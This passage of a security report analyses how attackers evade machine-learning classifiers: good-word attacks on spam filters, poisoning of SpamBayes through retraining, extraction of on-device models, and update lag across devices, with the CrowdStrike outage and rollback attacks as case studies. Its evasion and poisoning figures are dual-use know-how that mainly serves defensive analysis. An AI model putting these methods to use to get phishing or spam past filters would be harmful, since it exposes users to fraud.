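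The method still works after retraining, though. Adding three other innocent words, as rare in spam as the first three used to be, would lower the score to about −0.5.

### Good-word attacks

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words such an attack needs. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. One filter used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which here amounts to logistic regression. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, and how many test emails the spammer had to send to find those words.

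| How the spammer found the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with archived spam | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| Testing words until enough worked | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Testing further to find the strongest words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. The figures in the first row somewhat overstate how well a spammer would do, since each comes from the best of four text collections, and the best collection for one filter was the worst for the other.

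The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but it was easier to fool with tested words because it gave some words very large weights. A vendor that picks each new version by its accuracy on ordinary inputs could therefore release one that is easier to evade.

Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. If the filter ran on the spammer's own device and each test took five milliseconds, 69,000 tests would take less than six minutes.

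### Retraining on good words

Frequent retraining was the only defense that Lowd and Meek found effective. In their test, the spammer added up to 100 words per message from a list of 1,000. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. Lowd and Meek retrained each filter on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained the added words, and duplicated these messages to give them extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more.

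The spammer in this test kept using the old word lists, so the result measures only the survival rate. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words. They also chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on the test data, which probably makes the retrained filters look slightly better than they are.

### Tricks that died out and tricks that lasted

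Spammers also disguise the structure of a message, for example by breaking up words with invisible web code or forging technical headers. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb tracked such tricks month by month through three years of archived spam. They used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with hundreds of rules, each of which detects one trick.

Irwin and Friedman report in *Spam Construction Trends* that of Pu and Webb's 495 tricks, 236 (48%) fell to zero or nearly zero during the period, which Pu and Webb called extinction. Another 64 (13%) were still in steady use at the end, which they called co-existence. The remaining 195 (39%) fluctuated or followed mixed patterns. When Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007, they classed 51% of tricks as extinct and 31% as co-existing. Their definition of extinction also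 covers tricks that rarely appeared in their mail, so the 51% may overstate how many died out.

Pu and Webb thought spammers abandoned some tricks because filters had learned to detect them, while other tricks kept working despite the filters or depended on outside conditions. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues tested this by running six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The table shows how common some tricks were before and after SpamAssassin added a rule against them.

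| Trick | Year of the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty imitation of an Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Sender address ending in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Numeric address as the sending computer's name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
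| Drug names | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Most tricks became less common after a rule appeared, but the rule was not always the cause. For instance, disguises based on web code started to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin added rules against them in June 2004. Other filters may have caught them earlier.

Several of the tricks that disappeared were ones a spammer could fix by correcting the mailing software. Half of the ten persistent tricks that Guerra and colleagues list concern the name a sending computer gives for itself. Spammers were moving to networks of hijacked computers during this period, which could have made these tricks more common whatever the filters did. A trick's persistence also does not prove it worked, because the archive contains all spam sent to its decoy addresses, including messages filters would have blocked.

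### Old spam and new rules

Spammers can download each SpamAssassin release and test messages against it, as attackers can with an on-device classifier. SpamAssassin's record gives some support to frequent updates. Of the six releases studied, the January 2007 release was the best for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007. Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers noticed the new rules and changed their methods. The releases were nine to 29 months apart, so the data cannot show whether weekly releases would have worked better.

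Many spammers did not adapt. One group of messages still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, although the two newest filter releases detected 99% of that group. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used old software or still believed that their methods worked. They also cite Sullivan, who had earlier analyzed 2,500 messages and concluded that spam changes slowly. Updates can therefore stop many attacks even if skilled attackers get around them quickly.

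Updating the rules also left gaps. The 2009 release added 92 rules and removed 253. One group of messages, common before 2002, got past nearly all the rules in every release tested, probably because the developers had dropped the relevant rules when this spam became rare. These messages became slightly more common again toward 2010. So did spam that the 2007 release detected better than the 2009 one, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed the gap. The researchers propose combining old and new filters, which would also help with the antivirus regressions described earlier.

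### Anticipating the spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tried to build a filter that allows for the spammer's response in advance. In *FlipIt* and the Stackelberg models the players decide when to move or which system to use, whereas here the spammer decides how to change a message. Each change has a cost, and the spammer looks for the cheapest set that gets the message through:

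minimize the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ score − threshold

If this cost is less than the value of getting the message through, the spammer makes the changes. Otherwise the message goes out unaltered.

The filter works backward from this rule. For each message x′ that it receives, it finds the spam messages x that the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

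P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x for which A(x) = x′

A(x) is the spammer's best alteration of x, which may be no change. A message with just enough innocent words to pass the filter now looks suspicious, because a spammer following this rule would have produced that message.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter that anticipates a spammer's changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any changes, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. The anticipating filter missed 93 with the added words. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164. The anticipating filter wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message.

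The anticipating filter can be built without examples of the attack, whereas a filter can be retrained only after somebody reports some. But it is designed for a spammer who knows the original filter perfectly, always evades it with the least possible effort and does not know that it has been adjusted. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. The last one is false for a shipped model, because the attacker can read the adjusted filter. The calculation also covers only messages with just enough innocent words to pass the original filter, so a spammer who added a few more might still get through.

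Dalvi and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds in which both sides adapted. The anticipating filter did much better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached a stable state. When the spammer's favorite words became signs of spam, the spammer dropped them. Those words were then rare in spam in the next round, so the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail and the spammer went back to using them. Each new filter learned only from the latest round of mail. Keeping older attacks in the training data would probably dampen the cycle.

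### Poisoning a filter that learns quickly

Retraining on reported spam also lets spammers influence the filter. In the invented example, a colleague's message containing "discount", "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday" scores −3.91 before retraining. Afterwards it scores 1.66, and the filter blocks it. The 100 reported messages make up less than 5% of the training data, and every report is correct.

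In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could do this deliberately. They studied SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and assumed that an organization retrained it periodically, such as weekly. The attacker sent messages full of ordinary words, which the organization correctly labelled as spam. When these made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. But a simple length check might catch the attack messages, which were very long. At 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

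A more targeted attack was designed to block a specific message, such as a competitor's bid. An attacker who could guess 30% of the message's words changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases, using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000.

Nelson and colleagues then screened each new message before training on it by checking whether it made a small trial filter worse. This test flagged every broad attack message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack, because the damage appears only when the target message arrives. Adjusting the filter's thresholds after each retraining protected legitimate mail but left almost all spam marked "unsure". Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes another proposal, to ignore common words or treat any word an attacker could easily guess as neutral.

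Faster retraining probably makes poisoning easier. It leaves less time to inspect new data, and giving recent messages extra weight, as Lowd and Meek did, also gives extra weight to any sent by an attacker. A vendor that retrains a phishing classifier every day on user reports would face the same problem.

### Gmail's filters in 2025 and 2026

Google does not appear to publish how often it retrains Gmail's spam models, but its announcements give some idea of the pace. In *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024), Google product manager Wen reported that a new language model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Google did not specify what the 20% refers to, and it cannot mean 20% more of all spam if Gmail was already blocking nearly all of it. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier,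 but Wen still expected attackers to adjust and launch a second wave within the same season.

Spam filters still have to deal with old tricks. Lowd and Meek mentioned spellings such as "vi@gra" in 2005, and Google later built a text model called RETVec largely to handle look-alike characters. RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection by 38% and reduced false alarms by almost 20%, according to Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade*. It changed how the filter represents text, which retraining the old model on new mail would not have done.

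Google has also tightened its requirements for bulk senders. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* reported in January 2026 that Gmail now permanently rejects bulk mail that does not comply, rather than sending it to the spam folder. Adding innocent words to a message does not get around these requirements.

These filters, like Gmail's file-type classifier, run on Google's servers, so corrections take effect immediately and Google can see the messages spammers send to test them. Google can also compare mail and reports from more than 2.5 billion users. A classifier on an offline device receives no such reports, and no corrections until it reconnects.

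However, a server can fail for everyone at once. Google (2026) reported that an overload disrupted Gmail's spam checks for four hours and 53 minutes on January 24, 2026, and many messages arrived with a warning that Gmail had not scanned them. A classifier on the user's device would have kept working during the overload. Monitoring alerted engineers after ten minutes, and they changed the filter's configuration the same day to reduce the load.

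## Update logs and failure reports: slow devices, faulty releases and rollback

Unlike a correction to Gmail's filters, a new on-device classifier protects a device only after the device installs it, and some devices take months. Fast releases are also risky, because a faulty update can disable the computers it was meant to protect.

### From a new model to a working copy

Google documents this process for Chrome in some detail. Chrome's component updater delivers parts of the browser, such as data files and code libraries, separately from the browser itself. According to Chromium's *Component Updater* and related developer documents, a new model reaches a device roughly as follows:

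1. The developer puts the model into a compressed package with a version number and signs the package with a private cryptographic key. Google's *Chrome OS Ml Service* describes how teams that work on ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system, do this with a trained model.
2. The browser asks Google's server for updates. The component updater starts asking six minutes after the browser opens.
3. The server decides what to send. In a related Chrome system for prediction models, the browser reports which model it has, and the server sends another only if that one is out of date, as the Chromium source code explains. For ChromeOS, Google can also sort devices into groups and choose which version each group gets.
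4. The browser downloads the package, verifies it and unpacks it.
5. The browser loads the new model and starts using it. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) says that Chrome keeps running the old version of its Gemini Nano language model while it downloads the new one, then switches without a restart.

An update can fail at any of these steps. For example, Chrome deletes Gemini Nano when disk space runs low and does not download it again until an application requests it. Chrome's phishing detector often failed at the last step, when the browser could not load a model.

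The signature proves who made the package but does not hide its contents. An attacker can also check for updates far more often than an ordinary browser does, and so will usually have the new model before most users.

How often ordinary devices check for new models depends on the software. Chrome checks for a new Gemini Nano when the browser starts, so a browser left open for a week may not check during that time. Chrome checks daily for the small sets of extra weights that adapt Gemini Nano to particular tasks. An older Chromium test file for the prediction-model system is based on a check every 24 hours plus a short random delay.

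### How long devices take to update

A vendor can ship a classifier inside an app, as a separate component or with the operating system, which is the slowest route. 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) and MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) report Apple's figures for iOS 26, which cover iPhones that used the App Store on a given day. The iOS 27 figure in Vaculík's *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci* (2026) is weaker evidence because it comes from a Czech website's own tracking. heise online's *New numbers on version distribution* and Sharma's *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (2026) report Google's Android figures, which cover devices that contacted Google's app store within a seven-day period.

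| System | Time since release | Share of devices on this version or a newer one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 | 82 days | 60.7% | Vaculík |
| iOS 26 | 150 days | 66% | 9to5Mac |
| iOS 26 | 265 days | 79% | MacRumors |
| Android 17 | About 4 months | 1% | Sharma |
| Android 16 | Almost 6 months | 7.5% | heise online |
| Android 16 | About 16 months | 26.4% | Sharma |

In October 2026, 43.6% of Android devices still ran Android 13 or older, partly because phone makers have to adapt each Android version to their own models. According to heise online, Samsung didn't release Android 15 for most of its devices until April 2025, although Google had released it the year before.

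These figures overstate the delay for security fixes. Apple still patches older systems, and in October 2026 it released fixes for iOS 18 and iOS 26 as well as iOS 27. A vendor could send new models to old systems in the same way, but it would have to test each model on all of them. Vendors also hold back some updates on purpose. Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, but waited 24 days before making it the main update offered to people still on iOS 26.

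Apps update faster. *Who's left behind?* (Rula, Richter and colleagues, 2020) studied about 35,000 applications between April 2016 and January 2020, using the logs of a large content delivery network, a company whose servers deliver websites and downloads for others. Requests usually include the application's version, so the researchers could measure how quickly each new version spread. For the median application, it took four days on iPhones and 38 days on Android for 75% of requests to come from a new version or a later one.

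One 2016 version of Chrome for Android accounted for half of all requests in eight days. It took 81 days for 75% of requests to come from that version or a newer one, and 423 days to reach 90%. The version itself never exceeded 63%, because Google replaced it before the slower devices had installed it. Rula and colleagues found that versions generally spread further when they stayed the newest for longer. They counted requests rather than devices, so people who browse a lot count for more.

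The PlayStation 4 games console, the only embedded device in the comparison, updated fastest. For about 65% of its applications, the new version accounted for 90% of requests within a day. The console downloads updates while nobody is using it, and many online games will not run without the latest version. Few cameras or routers give their owners such a strong reason to update, so the console is probably a best case for embedded devices.

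In September 2026, starting with Chrome 153, Google began releasing a new version of Chrome every two weeks instead of every four, as it announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes*. Companies that need more time can use Extended Stable, a version of Chrome that remains on an eight-week cycle, according to Google's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*. On either schedule, a classifier built into the browser could not change weekly.

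Delivering the model as a separate component avoids that limit, and Chrome's phishing models already arrive separately from the browser. Google notes that turning off browser updates does not stop component updates, which administrators have to turn off separately. Component delivery is the only one of the three routes that suits weekly or daily rotation. Nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly a model delivered this way reaches users.

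### Frequent releases to slow devices

The following calculation is an illustration and does not describe any real product. Suppose that devices check for updates at random moments, with an average of m days between checks. After t days, a share e^(−t/m) of them has not yet checked and still runs an older version. Averaging this over an update interval of T days gives

average share not on the newest version = (m/T) · (1 − e^(−T/m))

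If m is three days, about 39% of devices are out of date at any time with weekly releases, and 85% with daily ones. Checking at regular intervals would reduce this somewhat. With daily releases, half of the devices would be out of date on average if each checked once a day at its own hour, compared with 63% if they checked at random times, averaging once a day.

Daily releases leave more devices out of date, but they reduce the average age of the model on a device, m + T/2, from 6.5 days to 3.5. This helps against concept drift and against attacks that the vendor has already added to the training data.

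It is a much smaller gain against an attacker who extracts every version, because attacks on old versions keep their value in a slow fleet, which the basic timing formula left out. Suppose the attacker combines the necessary changes into one page that works on every version extracted so far. The only devices that escape fresh attacks are those that have installed the newest version before the attacker has finished with it. If the re-attack time a is no longer than T, this gives

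average attack success = w − (w − s) · [a − m(1 − e^(−a/m))]/T

where w is the white-box success rate and s the survival rate. The table uses the same values as before, 0.90 for w, 0.35 for s and half a day for a.

| Average time between checks | Out of date, weekly releases | Out of date, daily releases | Average attack success, daily releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all devices update at once | 0% | 0% | 0.63 |
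| 6 hours | 4% | 25% | 0.74 |
| 1 day | 14% | 63% | 0.84 |
| 3 days | 39% | 85% | 0.88 |
| 10 days | 72% | 95% | 0.89 |

When devices check for updates every three days on average, the vendor loses nearly all the benefit of moving to daily releases. Releasing models more than once a day hardly helps. A new model every half day reduced average attack success to 0.35 when all devices updated at once, but reduces it only to 0.86 here. Even with a new model every minute, average attack success would be 0.82, because only about 15% of devices would have checked within the past half day. To reduce it further, the vendor would have to make devices check more often.

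The calculation favors the attacker in one respect, because a page made to fool many versions may fool each of them less often than a page made for one. The loss may be small, since more than 90% of joint attacks in the versioning experiments by Ding and colleagues fooled every earlier version.

The assumption that devices check for updates at random also favors the vendor. A new version of Chrome for Android reached half of all devices within eight days. With random checks it would have reached 90% within 27 days, but it took 423. Real fleets contain a group of devices that update far more slowly than the rest, and rotation barely helps the people who use them.

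Rula and colleagues found more outdated applications on older phones and in less developed regions. In every country, at least 10% of requests came from software more than three months out of date. A phisher who targets owners of old phones could keep using old attacks for a long time.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software to companies and government agencies. A program called a sensor runs on customers' computers and checks for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

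On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a small configuration file that configured Windows sensors to detect a new kind of suspicious behavior. Computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but this did not restart the computers that had already failed. Airlines canceled 5,078 flights worldwide, according to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

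A definition file specified 21 input values for this type of rule, but the code in CrowdStrike's sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because the tests and the first four rules of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the rules released on July 19 did require it, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the rule because it was also designed as if the sensor supplied 21 values.

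CrowdStrike sent the file to all affected customer sensors without a staged rollout. A short trial on a small group would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because computers crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor an event of the relevant type.

The file was not a machine-learning model. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) distinguishes two channels.

| | Sensor releases | Rapid content updates |
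|---|---|---|
| What they contain | Program code and on-device models | Rules for matching behavior |
| Rollout before the failure | CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters, then everyone | Everyone at once |
| Customer control before the failure | Could stay one or two versions behind | None over the timing |

CrowdStrike compiles its on-device models into the sensor and does not update them from the cloud, so they change only with the slow sensor releases. The failure is therefore not direct evidence about the danger of replacing models. But a vendor that wanted to rotate models every day would have to move them from a slow channel like this one to a fast one, and a model file can go wrong in the same way as a rule file. If a new model expects 21 features and the program on the device extracts 20, the program could crash or, perhaps worse, produce a stream of wrong verdicts.

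The slow channel also leaves old models in use by design. A customer that stays two versions behind is running a model that attackers have had since its release.

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault within weeks. It added checks on the number of inputs, both when it builds the sensor and when the sensor runs, and began testing every field with specific values. New rules now go to a small test group before larger ones, with a waiting period at each stage. By the following summer, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), sensors could also detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode. Customers can set different schedules for test machines and critical systems, or lock a system to one version of the content. These options reduce the damage from a bad update, but each can also lengthen the adoption lag.

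An earlier failure was closer to what a retrained classifier might do. On April 21, 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus program caused it to flag svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. Computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3 restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Many could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. The update was in the right format and ran as intended, so a check like the one CrowdStrike later added would not have caught the error. McAfee would have caught it by using the update to scan a standard copy of Windows before the release.

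### Staging against speed

Microsoft uses different procedures for Defender's monthly and daily updates. The monthly updates can change kernel drivers. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* says that these drivers are tested for weeks, and that monthly updates go first to the company's own employees and millions of internal devices. Customers who signed up for the beta channel get them next, followed by those in the preview channel. Microsoft then extends the release from 10% to 100% of the remaining devices. Organizations can ask for late delivery, including a fixed 48-hour delay for critical systems.

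Microsoft says it cannot put the daily updates through the same process because customers need them too often. Instead, it reduces the risk by keeping them out of the kernel, so a faulty update might stop Defender from working properly but should not crash Windows. Microsoft still stages these updates, starting with internal devices, and completes the cycle several times a day. Daily model releases would fit this procedure better than the first.

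In 2026, Microsoft separated endpoint detection updates from the monthly Windows update. They now arrive through Microsoft Update, which already delivers other parts of Defender, and usually need no restart. To receive them, a device must already have a Windows update from July or August 2025, or a later one (Microsoft, 2026), so computers that are far behind on Windows updates will miss the faster channel too. Organizations that install updates by hand also have to add the new package to their routine.

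Staged releases work against rotation because they give attackers early access to the new model. Suppose a vendor sends a model to 1% of devices, extends it to 10% after six hours, and sends it to everyone 18 hours later. An attacker with a device in the first group can extract the model immediately. If the re-attack time is 12 hours, new attacks are ready 12 hours before the last 90% of devices can install the model, so those devices never run it before attacks on it exist. Joining an early group may be easy, since beta and preview programs often accept anyone.

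Shorter stages would help, but how short they can be depends on the fault. A crash on start-up shows within minutes on a few hundred devices. False alarms on unusual files take longer to appear. If a new model wrongly blocks a program that one device in 10,000 uses, a first group of 1,000 devices has only about a 10% chance of including a device that uses it. A group of 30,000 has a 95% chance, but the vendor still can't learn of the mistake until someone runs the program.

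A vendor that releases daily would probably need a short trial to detect crashes and a large archive of legitimate files or pages to test for false alarms before release, without waiting for users. These tests would catch failures like CrowdStrike's and McAfee's within hours but miss some rarer ones, which have more chances to occur with daily releases. If each release had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be about 5% with weekly releases and about 31% with daily ones.

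### Rollback as a repair and as an attack

After a faulty release, the quickest fix is often to return to the previous version. Microsoft lets administrators roll the endpoint detection software back to the previous version, if the device has kept a copy, or to the version that came with Windows. The latter is always available but may be very old. Microsoft advises caution when rolling back a large group of devices.

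Rolling a classifier back to an earlier version also lets attacks built against that version succeed again at the full white-box rate. A vendor with a tested but unreleased model in reserve could send that instead.

An attacker may also try to cause a rollback. Someone who controls the connection between a device and its update server, or who has gained limited control of the device, could offer it an outdated model that is easy to evade. A device that checks only the signature would accept the old model, because the vendor did sign it.

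A version counter prevents this. The device stores the lowest version number c that it will accept, and installs a package with version number v only if

the signature is valid and v ≥ c

After a new version has proved reliable, the device raises the counter c to that version's number, and c never goes down. The version number has to be inside the signed part of the package, or an attacker could change it. The counter needs protected storage, because malicious software could otherwise reset it.

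If version 12 wrongly blocks a bank's website, the vendor can still restore version 11 by signing its weights again and releasing them as version 13, which the device accepts as an upgrade. If the device has not yet raised its counter c to 12, it can also return to its stored copy of version 11 without a download. An attacker can use that second route too, so waiting longer to raise the counter gives both the vendor and the attacker more time to use it.

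A counter does not help if the attacker blocks all updates, leaving the device on its current version. The Update Framework, a public specification for secure software updates, calls this a freeze attack and defends against it with signed expiry dates. A device that has received no valid update by the expiry date can detect that something is wrong. For a classifier that changes daily, the date could be only a few days ahead, but phones that had been off or offline would then often raise false alarms. Designers would also have to decide whether a device should keep using an expired model, since an old phishing detector is usually better than none.

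For most attacks on classifiers, forced rollback is a smaller danger than slow updating. A phisher normally has no control over a victim's phone or its connection to the vendor. Malware with full control of a computer can often switch off the antivirus program, so it has little need to restore a weaker model. Version counters require few resources and are worth having. However, they protect only devices that have already installed the newer version, and a phisher can find many that have not.

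## Cost estimates: extracting each new model against training it

Each release costs the vendor money even if nothing goes wrong, and attackers must also spend something to extract the new model. Both sides pay some of these costs once and others with every release.

| | Paid once | Paid for every release |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Finding the model in the software, learning how the program prepares its inputs, writing tools | Copying the new weights, rerunning the tools, checking the results |
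| Vendor | Building a system for training, testing and delivery | Data, labels, training, false-alarm tests, delivery |

When a release changes only the model's weights, the attacker incurs the recurring costs of extraction again. The attacker has to redo the initial work only if a release changes how the software stores the model or prepares its inputs.

### What extraction takes

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) analyzed 46,753 Android apps in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, using deliberately simple methods to estimate what a knowledgeable but not very skilled attacker could do. The survey's 66% extraction rate for protected models, mentioned earlier, is based on only 29 models. The researchers extracted 18 of them, which is 62%. Those 18 models, or others with the same protection, appeared in 347 apps, so one extraction can be useful against many apps.

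Unusual protection adds work to the first extraction. One app encrypted both the model and the code that ran it, and the automatic tool failed until the researchers examined the app by hand. In a pilot for *THEMIS* (2025), an earlier automatic method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, partly because developers can write their own decryption functions. Newer tools work better, including the automatic extractor mentioned earlier, from *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024).

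These success rates are for first extractions. As with Chrome, extracting the model from the next version of the same app should take much less work if the vendor keeps the same format and protection.

Vendors can't easily change the format. *Breaking SafetyCore* explains that most apps rely on a few standard programs for running models, because writing a fast one for every kind of phone hardware is inefficient. Google's SafetyCore model was an unencrypted file in a standard format. A vendor can instead compile the model into machine code, but *NeuroDeX* and several earlier tools are designed to reverse that.

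### What a new version takes

Sun and colleagues also estimated what a thief saves by not developing an image model. At the prices of the time, labelling 750,000 images would cost $9,000 at the lowest rate, $0.012 per item, and $630,000 at the highest, $0.84. Storage and a rented graphics processor running all year would cost $38,040, and five engineers $725,000. With the lower labelling cost, the total is $772,040, of which salaries make up 94%.

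Retraining an existing model is far cheaper than developing one. Ding and colleagues trained a pool of 50 small image classifiers in about ten hours on one graphics card. At the rental price in Sun and colleagues' estimate, $4.28 an hour, training the whole pool would cost about $43, or less than a dollar per model.

Expert labels can cost much more than computing. Kan and colleagues cite a rate of 80 apps labelled per analyst per day, and Sun and colleagues give a figure of $145,000 a year for an engineer, or $580 per working day. If an analyst cost the same as an engineer, each label would cost $7.25.

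Delivery costs depend on the size of the model and the number of devices. Most of the models that Sun and colleagues extracted were smaller than 4 megabytes, but a malware classifier was 20 megabytes. Weekly updates of a 3-megabyte model, about the size of Chrome's image classifier, add up to 156 megabytes per device per year. Weekly updates of a 20-megabyte model would add up to about a gigabyte per year, which matters to people with limited data plans.

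Public figures on what vendors pay for bandwidth and false-alarm testing are scarce, so the worked example below relies on assumptions for both.

### One year of weekly releases

The example assumes a vendor with 100 million devices and an attacker whose time is worth as much as an engineer's. The unit prices for salaries and computing come from Sun and colleagues, and the training time comes from Ding and colleagues. All other figures are assumptions.

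| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, once: build the system | One engineer for a year (time assumed) | $145,000 |
| Vendor, each release: labels | 10,000 labels at $0.10 (both assumed, price within the published range) | $1,000 |
| Vendor, each release: training | Ten hours on a rented graphics processor | $43 |
| Vendor, each release: false-alarm tests | Two days of an engineer's time (time assumed) | $1,160 |
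| Vendor, each release: delivery | 3 megabytes per device at $0.01 per gigabyte (price assumed) | $3,000 |
| Attacker, once: understand the software | 20 working days (time assumed) | $11,600 |
| Attacker, each release: extract and re-attack | One hour (time assumed) | $72.50 |

The vendor spends $5,203 on each release and about $416,000 over the year. The attacker spends about $15,400, three-quarters of it before the first re-attack. Each additional release costs the vendor 72 times as much as it costs the attacker.

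That ratio doesn't determine whether rotation is worthwhile, because the vendor is protecting many people. Under the earlier timing model, a release pays for itself only if it costs less than the extra losses fresh attacks would cause during one re-attack time. If that time is an hour, those losses would have to exceed about $125,000 a day, even if all devices updated at once.

This is 46 cents per device per year across 100 million devices. The relevant comparison is with losses from attacks crafted against the current model, not with all phishing losses, which could plausibly be that large. In the Chrome tests, most phishing sites got past the local classifier without any such attack. The vendor may also bear few of its users' losses.

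### Sharing, new formats and drift

The table shows how the costs change under other assumptions.

| Case | Vendor's cost | Attackers' combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, only the weights change | $416,000 | $15,400 |
| 100 attackers, each working separately | $416,000 | $1,537,000 |
| 100 attackers, all supplied by one of them | $416,000 | $15,400 |
| One attacker, new format and features every week | $717,000 | $105,900 |
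| One attacker, new format and features four times a year | $439,000 | $22,300 |
| Extra cost of weekly releases if monthly ones are needed anyway | $208,000 | $2,900 |

Sharing has the largest effect on attackers' costs. If 100 attackers work separately, together they spend more than the vendor. If one supplies a finished tool to the rest, each attacker's share of the cost is about $154 a year, or $3 a week, before the supplier's profit. To cover a year's costs, a lone attacker would have to earn about $42 for every day that fresh attacks work, and a member of the group only 42 cents. Weekly rotation could therefore deter a small-time phisher who works alone, but hardly one who shares a tool.

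The example assumes that releases that change the format and features require ten more days of engineering from the vendor and three days of tool repairs from the attacker. These releases cost the vendor about twice as much as the others, but they lengthen the re-attack time from an hour to three days. With the earlier success rates of 0.90 for fresh attacks and 0.35 for old ones, average attack success falls from 0.90 to 0.66. Such a release pays for itself if fresh attacks cause extra losses of about $3,700 a day, instead of $125,000.

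The three days are a guess, and the vendor may not be able to make such changes every week. New features usually need new code, and Chrome releases a new version only every two weeks. The vendor may also run out of good new features, and weaker ones would make the classifier less accurate.

Concept drift lowers the cost of rotation because the vendor has to retrain anyway. If drift requires monthly releases, the vendor already has the release system and already pays for 12 of the 52 releases. The other 40 cost $208,000 and give the attacker 40 more hours of work. If drift required weekly retraining, rotation would cost nothing extra.

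The vendor could instead change the format and features in each of the 12 monthly releases. That would cost an extra $69,600 and delay the attacker by 36 days a year. The 40 extra weekly releases cost three times as much and delay the attacker by less than two days. This comparison would hold under quite different prices, since it depends mainly on the delay per release, which is about an hour for an extra weekly release and three days for a monthly release with a new format and features.

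### AI agents and reverse engineering

AI agents seem to be making the first-time work much cheaper, at least for small programs. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models puzzles that required finding an input a compiled program would accept. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 11 of 12 newly written puzzles within the five-minute limit, at an average cost of $0.86 per attempt, or $0.94 per puzzle solved. It solved only three of eight public puzzles, at $1.59 per attempt, or $4.24 per puzzle solved. The new puzzles had only 17 to 54 lines of source code.

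*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with human analysts on two small programs. Three models understood the programs about as well as the ten best-performing people. They took about 11 minutes per program, while those people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. Anyone can download one of the three, Kimi K3, and run it privately, so its developer could not cut off an attacker who did so.

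Larger programs are harder because the strongest models read code from all over a program and must have room to keep it in memory. Doria and colleagues estimated that 1.9% to 39.1% of real programs, depending on the group, would not fit even in a memory of a million tokens, the units of text these models process.

Reports from October 2026 describe AI agents working on much larger programs. Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of old video games from the finished programs, a process called decompilation. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), published by 404 Media, reported that decomp.dev, a site for these projects, was closing because AI had overrun the community. The site's administrator said that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, and that newer models such as GPT-6-Astra had greatly sped up the work.

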